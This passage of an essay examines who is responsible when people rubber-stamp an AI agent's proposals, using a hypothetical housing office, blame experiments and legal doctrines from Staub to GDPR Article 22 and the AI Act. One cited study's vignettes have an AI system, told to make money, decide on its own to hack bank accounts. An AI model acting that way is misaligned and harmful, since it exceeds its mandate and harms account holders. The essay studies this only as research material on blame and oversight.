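A bad approval may let a mistake through. Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that the way a decision is made can also be wrong, even when the decision itself is correct. She thinks someone sentenced to prison or denied a life-saving treatment deserves a decision by a person who appreciates what it means for his life. Someone who decides in this way bears the decision's moral weight.

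Susienka bases this on recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect we owe people simply because they are people. Judges and doctors also have particular duties to the defendants and patients in front of them. She argues that an AI system cannot fulfil these duties because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. She holds that someone who reports an AI system's conclusion without endorsing it as their own fails to act as a moral agent.

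Her main examples are more serious than the loss of a rent subsidy, but losing a home can be life-changing, and housing officers plausibly have duties to their tenants. Ben's signature does not meet her standard, because he did not know who the tenant was and so could not have appreciated what the decision meant for her. This would be true even if the income record had been correct and the tenant had rightly lost her subsidy.

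Ana comes much closer to the standard, since she read the file and endorsed the decision as her own. But Susienka also wants the same person to communicate the decision, and in the housing office the agent writes the letter. Ana might have to sign the letter herself or telephone the tenant to meet the standard fully.

Susienka doubts that having a human review an AI system's decisions and sign the paperwork would be enough, partly because psychological and institutional pressures make it unlikely that reviewers would often override the system. Even reviewers who later accepted blame for mistakes might not have taken the decision seriously as a decision about a particular person, which seems to require knowing what is at stake at the time.

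Ben could partly make up for this. If the tenant complained, he could read her file, meet her and admit that he had not looked at it before. That would show her some respect, but it would still be true that no one had considered her before taking her money away.

Susienka's argument shows why a tenant might object to a rubber stamp that reached the right result, but not that a human decision is always better. A tired official can treat people as numbers without software, and a tenant might prefer an accurate machine to an attentive officer who is prejudiced against her. Susienka accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment may reasonably want an AI system to decide.

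### How people judge responsibility

The experiments described here examine how people assign responsibility when an AI system is involved, but none tested an approval like Ben's. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, overseers whom the AI system left with a single action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did. They also decided faster and more accurately in the earlier rounds, because the AI system always left them the correct action.

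Participants in every group held the AI system and its developer about equally responsible. Faas and colleagues worry that participants were treating the system as a moral agent. Overseers who assume that a system has already taken moral considerations into account may be more willing to accept its recommendations.

How responsible someone feels can differ from how responsible they are. A careless driver may feel no guilt, and a train driver may feel terrible about a death he could not have prevented. But if a single button makes Ben feel that the outcome has little to do with him, he may take less care over it.

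In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) surveyed outside observers instead of the people involved. In five online studies, British and American participants read about a person and an AI system that contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They rated from 0 to 100 how much each had caused the losses and how much each was to blame. The first study had 50 participants, and the others had about 160 each. The table gives the average blame ratings from the second and third studies.

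| What happened in the story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The person tells the AI system to hack accounts, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| The person tells it to make money, and it decides to hack accounts | 50 | 74 |
| The AI system chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI system tells the person to hack accounts, and the person does | 87 | 57 |
| The AI system tells the person to make money, and the person decides to hack accounts | 94 | 25 |

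When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants blamed the person more than the AI system, whichever of them gave the order. They also rated the person as more of a cause of the losses. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI system as less free to disobey than a human. When only one party had chosen the hacking, participants blamed that party more, whether it was the person or the AI system.

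Like the person in the second row, Ben had a harmless aim and did not know in detail what the agent was doing, but he was given a proposal to read and that person was not. Ana is more like the person in the first row, because she knew what the agent would do and wanted it done, though she had good reason to think it was right. To find out how people judge a rubber stamp, researchers would need to test a story in which someone approves a plan without reading it.

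Blame also depended on how many parties the story mentioned. Carro and Lagnado told some participants that the AI system consisted of a language model, which planned the hacking, and a separate tool, which carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, this lowered the user's average blame from about 50 to 28, although their actions were the same. Mentioning a careless developer also lowered the ratings for the user, but hardly changed those for the AI system. An office could therefore change how much people blame Ben just by describing its software in more or less detail.

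This is a reason not to treat such ratings as a guide to what people deserve, because Ben's fault can't depend on whether somebody describes the housing agent as one system or two. The ratings are better evidence of what juries, managers and newspapers are likely to think.

Another experiment suggests that people's judgements about causes may depend on their judgements about fault. *Mediators or Alternative Explanations* reports that when a human action links a cause to its effect, people usually still accept the original cause as an explanation. They treat the human action as an alternative explanation only if it violates a norm. Ana did her job properly, so people might say that the false record caused her tenant to lose the subsidy, but that Ben caused his tenant to lose hers.

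Hart and Honoré's test gives the opposite result, because only Ana's decision was informed, and an informed decision breaks the causal chain. The experiment does not refute their test, but it suggests that people who say "Ben did it" may partly mean that Ben did something wrong. What people naturally say may therefore be an unreliable guide to whose act it was.

Participants rated the AI system's blame at more than 70 out of 100 when it had chosen the hacking itself, although most philosophers deny that current software can deserve blame. The participants may disagree with the philosophers, or they may have meant only that the system was the source of the problem, as when we blame the weather or a flat battery.

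## How courts and statutes treat approvals and rubber stamps

Long before software made recommendations, judges had to decide whose decision an approved recommendation was. Most of their answers concern liability, a legal duty to pay for a harm or put it right. A court can hold an employer liable without finding that the person who signed, or anyone else in particular, committed the alleged act.

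### The cat's paw

In American employment law, a "cat's paw" case is one in which a biased subordinate gets an unsuspecting manager to dismiss somebody. The name comes from a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling roasting chestnuts out of a fire. The cat burns its paws, and the monkey takes the chestnuts.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician whose Army Reserve duty took him away one weekend a month and two to three weeks a year. His supervisor, Janice Mulally, and her supervisor, Michael Korenchuk, resented these absences, and Mulally asked a colleague to help her "get rid of him". In January 2004 she gave Staub a warning for leaving his work area, under a rule that he said did not exist. The warning required him to report to Mulally or Korenchuk whenever he had no patients.

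In April, Korenchuk told Linda Buck, the hospital's vice president of human resources, that Staub had left his desk without informing a supervisor. Staub said he had left Korenchuk a voicemail. Buck read Staub's personnel file and fired him. Staub complained that Mulally had invented the grounds for the warning, but Buck never asked Mulally about this. She talked to another personnel officer and kept to her decision.

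Staub sued the hospital under a federal statute that makes an employer liable if an employee's military service was "a motivating factor in the employer's action". He did not accuse Buck of hostility to his service. A jury awarded him $57,640, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because Buck had looked into the facts herself and had not relied wholly on one source.

The Supreme Court disagreed with the appeals court. It held that an employer is liable if a supervisor, out of hostility to military service, does something intended to cause a dismissal or similar measure, and this is a proximate cause of the measure. A proximate cause is one close enough to a harm for the law to attach liability to it. Buck's judgement was also a proximate cause, but the Court noted that injuries often have several. Her judgement would have displaced the supervisors' conduct as a cause only if it had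 been independent in origin and unforeseeable. For Hart and Honoré, a free, deliberate and informed decision is enough to break the chain of causation, although Buck may not have been informed enough to meet their test either.

The hospital argued that her investigation should at least protect it from liability. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, refused to make that a fixed rule. An employer is not liable if it proves that the investigation led to a dismissal for reasons unrelated to the biased report. But if the investigator takes the report into account without establishing that the dismissal was justified apart from it, the bias may still be a cause of the dismissal. Scalia observed that otherwise an employer could avoid liability by isolating a personnel official from the supervisors and asking her to read the file before each dismissal.

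Scalia thought that an employer whose investigation relies on the biased supervisor's facts has in effect delegated the fact-finding to that supervisor. This is very close to an approval step in which an officer reads only the summaries and so leaves the fact-finding to the housing agent.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, agreed that Staub could win but would have asked who actually held the power to decide. In his view, an employer whose manager merely rubber-stamps a recommendation has delegated the decision to whoever made it. The employer has delegated part of the decision if the manager is warned that the information may be tainted and does not investigate. But if the manager investigates reasonably and finds too little to dispute the information, the decision is still the manager's. Alito added that believing someone is not delegation, since a judge who believes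 a witness does not delegate the verdict to that witness. Scalia replied that a witness has no part in the events on trial, whereas the supervisors and Buck had all exercised authority that the hospital gave them.

Only Alito's approach settles whose decision a rubber stamp is. Under it, Ben's approvals are the decisions of whoever made the proposals, if software can hold delegated power at all. The majority did not need to choose between Buck and the two supervisors, because all three worked for the hospital. It also declined to combine the supervisors' motive with Buck's act to make a single wrong. It attributed both the motive and the responsibility for the dismissal to the supervisors, so its reasoning lends little support to the idea of a joint act.

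The rule does not transfer easily to software, because it requires a supervisor who intended the dismissal. The Court said that a merely foreseeable result would not be enough. The housing agent has no hostility towards anyone, and the employer who reported the wrong wages did not want the tenant to lose her subsidy. The point about causes does transfer. Ana's careful review relied on the false record without confirming it from another source, so her review doesn't stop the record from being a cause of the loss.

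### Saying yes afterwards

The law of agency covers cases where one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. If the agent does something without authority and the principal accepts it later, the acceptance is called ratification. American courts often take their rules on ratification from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Under section 4.01, ratification gives the act legal effect "as if" the agent had acted with authority. The words "as if" assign legal consequences without implying that the principal did anything at the time.

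The main condition for ratification is knowledge. The federal appeals court decision *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (9th Cir. 2018) sets out the rule from sections 4.01 and 4.06 of the *Restatement*. A principal who ratifies without knowing the material facts is not bound, unless she chose to ratify while aware that she lacked this knowledge. A court can find that she took this risk if she knew of something that would have led a reasonable person to investigate and ratified without doing so. In one of the *Restatement*'s examples, an agent buys a chandelier without authority, and the principal accepts the purchase without inspecting it, though she knows it came out of an old building. If the chandelier turns out to need expensive rewiring, she must pay for it.

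Flemming Kristensen received an unwanted text message advertising loans and sued three lenders and two marketing companies for ratifying it. The sender had never acted, or claimed to act, for four of the five, so there was nothing for them to ratify. The fifth, Click Media, had hired the sender and knew that it might advertise by text, but was not liable. Its contract required the sender to obey the law, and the court did not regard ordinary marketing as a warning sign that called for an investigation. By contrast, the law firm Proskauer reports that the court in *Henderson* held that USA Funds could have ratified its debt collectors' illegal conduct through wilful ignorance, because it had enough information about that conduct to require further investigation.

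Suppose the housing agent stopped payments before asking officers to confirm its decisions, and we treat the officers as principals. Ana would not know that the wages belonged to another woman, and nothing in the file would make her suspect it, so there is a good argument that her confirmation would not bind her. Ben would be bound because he would know that he had not looked. This is almost the reverse of the answer to "Who ended the subsidy?", since Ana has the better claim to have ended it. The rule sensibly puts the risk of a mistake on the person who knowingly skipped the check, but it does not explain who acted.

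American courts do not always state the rule this way. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by a principal with full knowledge of all relevant events. Read literally, that would excuse Ben too and reward people for not reading what they sign. The *Restatement*'s exception for knowing ignorance avoids this.

### Why an earlier yes needs less knowledge

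Ana and Ben approve proposals before the agent carries them out. Agency law treats approval given beforehand as ordinary authority, which has looser conditions than ratification, the approval of an act already done. Ratification requires the principal to know the material facts and to make clear which act she is accepting. But as Deborah DeMott, who drafted the *Restatement*, explains in *Ratification*, a principal can consent in advance to everything an agent does on her behalf, without considering each deal or its terms. Hobbes's authority "without stint" works in much the same way.

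DeMott describes a client whose lawyer settled his injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a state bar fund for such cases. The other driver's insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping this payment. The court was not persuaded that he had clearly ratified it, since nothing he signed indicated that taking the fund's money would have that effect.

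Approval of a single proposal comes before the act, as authority does, but it concerns one definite act whose details are already available, as ratification does. Ben's ignorance of those details would hardly matter if courts treated his approval as authority, but if they treated it as ratification, they would ask whether he knew the facts or knew that he didn't. Even ordinary authority has exceptions that bring it closer to ratification. For instance, an agent who wants to sell his own property to his principal needs her specific consent because their interests conflict. By analogy, there is a case for requiring more than a click when the company that supplies an AI system gains from the action the system proposes.

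Legal systems also treat silence differently. In Germany, a third party who has dealt with an unauthorised agent can ask the principal whether she accepts the contract, and if she does not answer within two weeks, the law treats her as having refused. Belgian law can treat a long silence as acceptance. An office that counted proposals as approved after an hour without an answer would be closer to the Belgian rule, though an hour is far shorter than the silence that rule involves. DeMott explains such differences by the weight each system gives to the principal's consent and to fairness towards the people the agent dealt with. Fairness to those people can justify holding a principal to an act she never really chose.

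### Approving a decision and its basis

A person can approve a subordinate's decision without approving the reasons for it. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this distinction in *St. Louis v. Praprotnik* (1988). James Praprotnik, an architect for the city of St. Louis, won an appeal against a suspension. His next evaluations were worse, and two years after the appeal his superiors transferred him to another agency, which gave him clerical work and later laid him off. He sued the city, claiming retaliation.

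Under the statute he used, a city is liable for its employees' wrongs only when they result from its own policies or customs. The court therefore had to decide whether the alleged retaliation was the city's act or only that of some of its officials. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that if the officials with final authority over policy "approve a subordinate's decision and the basis for it", their approval counts as the city's. But "simply going along" with a subordinate's decisions, or failing to investigate the reasons for them, does not transfer the power to make policy. Going along may only show that the superiors assumed the subordinate was following the rules.

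Suppose the housing office's director signs a weekly list of ended subsidies. One tenant is on it because an officer dislikes her religion, though the list gives her income as the reason. The director has approved ending her subsidy but not the officer's reason, so under O'Connor's test the discrimination is not the city's policy. It would be the city's policy if the director had known the officer's reason and signed anyway.

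Only four justices supported O'Connor's opinion, but according to the UMKC School of Law, a majority endorsed her position a year later in *Jett v. Dallas Independent School District*. Justice William Brennan agreed that St. Louis should win the appeal but called her theory of city liability too narrow and unrealistic. He wanted courts to look at who actually held the power to make policy, because otherwise a city could escape liability for the acts of almost everyone who makes policy in practice.

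O'Connor's opinion in *Praprotnik* contrasts sharply with Alito's in *Staub*. Alito treats a manager who rubber-stamps a decision as having delegated it, which makes the employer liable for the person who received it. O'Connor reasons that superiors who merely go along with a subordinate have not delegated their authority, so the city is not liable for what the subordinate did. The two justices were interpreting different statutes, and O'Connor was concerned with the power to make policy, not with single decisions. Still, the comparison shows that carelessness by the person at the top can either create an organisation's liability or prevent it.

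O'Connor did allow that a city is liable when a series of decisions amounts to a custom that the superiors must have known about. One unread approval by Ben would probably not be a custom, but three hundred every afternoon, under a quota that his manager set, might well be one.

### Token involvement under data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions about them that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects or affect them significantly (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The law permits such decisions in some cases, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but usually with safeguards that include a right to have a human intervene.

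Under guidelines that EU data protection regulators revised in 2018, an organisation cannot stop a decision from counting as "solely" automated by adding an employee who presses a button. Human involvement must be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies automated results without influencing them does not meet this standard.

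Under these guidelines, ending a subsidy on Ben's approval would probably be a solely automated decision. He has the authority to refuse and presumably the competence, but he considers no data and has no real influence on the result. The same click from Ana would make it a human decision. None of the other rules comes as close to distinguishing a deliberated approval from a rubber stamp. But the guidelines classify the decision in order to protect the tenant, and they do not say that the software acted or that Ben did nothing.

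### When the score is the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union placed the decision at an earlier step, before any human was involved. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends this score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to the applicant, OQ, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, the agency described its method only in general terms and maintained that the lenders made the decisions.

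The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. If only the lender's refusal counted, applicants would be less protected, because the lender would have to explain the decision without knowing how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

Verfassungsblog points out that it was far from obvious that a score could be a decision. The Court relied on the German court's description of the facts, which said that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. That statistic describes outcomes and, like any approval rate, does not show whether the lenders had checked each case and agreed. The phrase "draws strongly" is better than the statistic because it concerns what the lender relied on. It also covers more than rubber stamps, since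 a lender could spend an hour on an application and still let the score determine the result.

The judgment gives SCHUFA the duties that go with a decision, but a refusal by the lender can also be a decision. The Court left OQ's own dispute to the national court because, as the CJEU explains, its role in references of this kind is to interpret EU law.

Although the judgment concerned a score that one organisation passed to another, an office can learn from it that the important decision can be made before a person gives final approval. If the housing office bought eligibility ratings from another company and its officers nearly always followed them, that company might have to explain the ratings to tenants.

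### Designing against automation bias

The EU's AI Act regulates approvals before anything has gone wrong. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

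Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. The medical students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment knew that the prescribing alerts were sometimes wrong, but false alerts still led them to make mistakes. A warning about the bias also wouldn't give Ben more than 48 seconds per file. The duty to provide people with authority and competence is more demanding, and an impossible quota arguably undermines it.

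For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally forbids acting on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. The second check helps if the two people make different mistakes, but not if each rubber-stamps the match because they assume the other has checked it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, as the *National Law Review* reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include assessing whether people qualify for essential public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI systems built into regulated products. Even then, Article 14 will not determine whose decision an approved proposal is. It sets out what an approver must be able to do, but an approver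 who can do all of it may still approve a proposal without examining it.

### The dispute over nH Predict

In most of these cases, courts could assign liability without saying exactly who had decided. A lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth raises that question more directly. It concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. The patients were insured through Medicare Advantage, in which private companies provide public insurance for older Americans.

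The plaintiffs, who include families of patients who have died, sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used the program's estimates in place of doctors' judgement and stopped paying for care that the patients' own doctors considered necessary. They also allege that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions. It says its physicians make those decisions, using Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

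In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims, mainly because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. The plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so if a program made them instead, UnitedHealth may have broken its promise. A court assumes at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide who had made the decisions.

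Both sides can agree that the denials were UnitedHealth's. They disagree about whether a physician's name on a denial means that a physician decided. The reversal rate is weak evidence of this, because patients who appeal may have unusually strong cases, and a doctor who considers a case carefully can still decide it wrongly. Better evidence would show what UnitedHealth's physicians did when a patient's records supported a longer stay than the program had predicted. The company's account is plausible if they regularly extended the stay. But if they kept to the predicted date regardless of the records, their approvals were rubber stamps, and patients did not get the decision they had been promised.

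### What a signature settles

When a rule depends on who made a decision, lawyers tend to check whether the person who approved it exercised independent judgement. Alito did so in *Staub*, as did the European regulators in their guidelines, and the claimants in the nH Predict case are in effect asking a court to do the same. O'Connor's requirement that superiors approve the basis of a decision is similar, because they must know the reason for a decision to approve it.

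But an approver's independent judgement does not always protect the employer. The hospital could be liable even though Buck looked into Staub's case herself. People can also be bound by approvals they gave without judgement, as when a principal ratifies an act knowing they lack the facts. Contract law is usually stricter and holds people to terms they did not read. These rules protect employees from hidden bias and let others rely on what was approved or signed. Courts can serve both purposes without finding that the person who signed was the one who acted.

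The same approval can therefore count differently under different rules. Ben's click on item 212 might not count as human involvement under Article 22, so the tenant could object that a machine had decided her case. The office still could not disown the decision, because it gave Ben the power to approve proposals and he used that power to approve this one.
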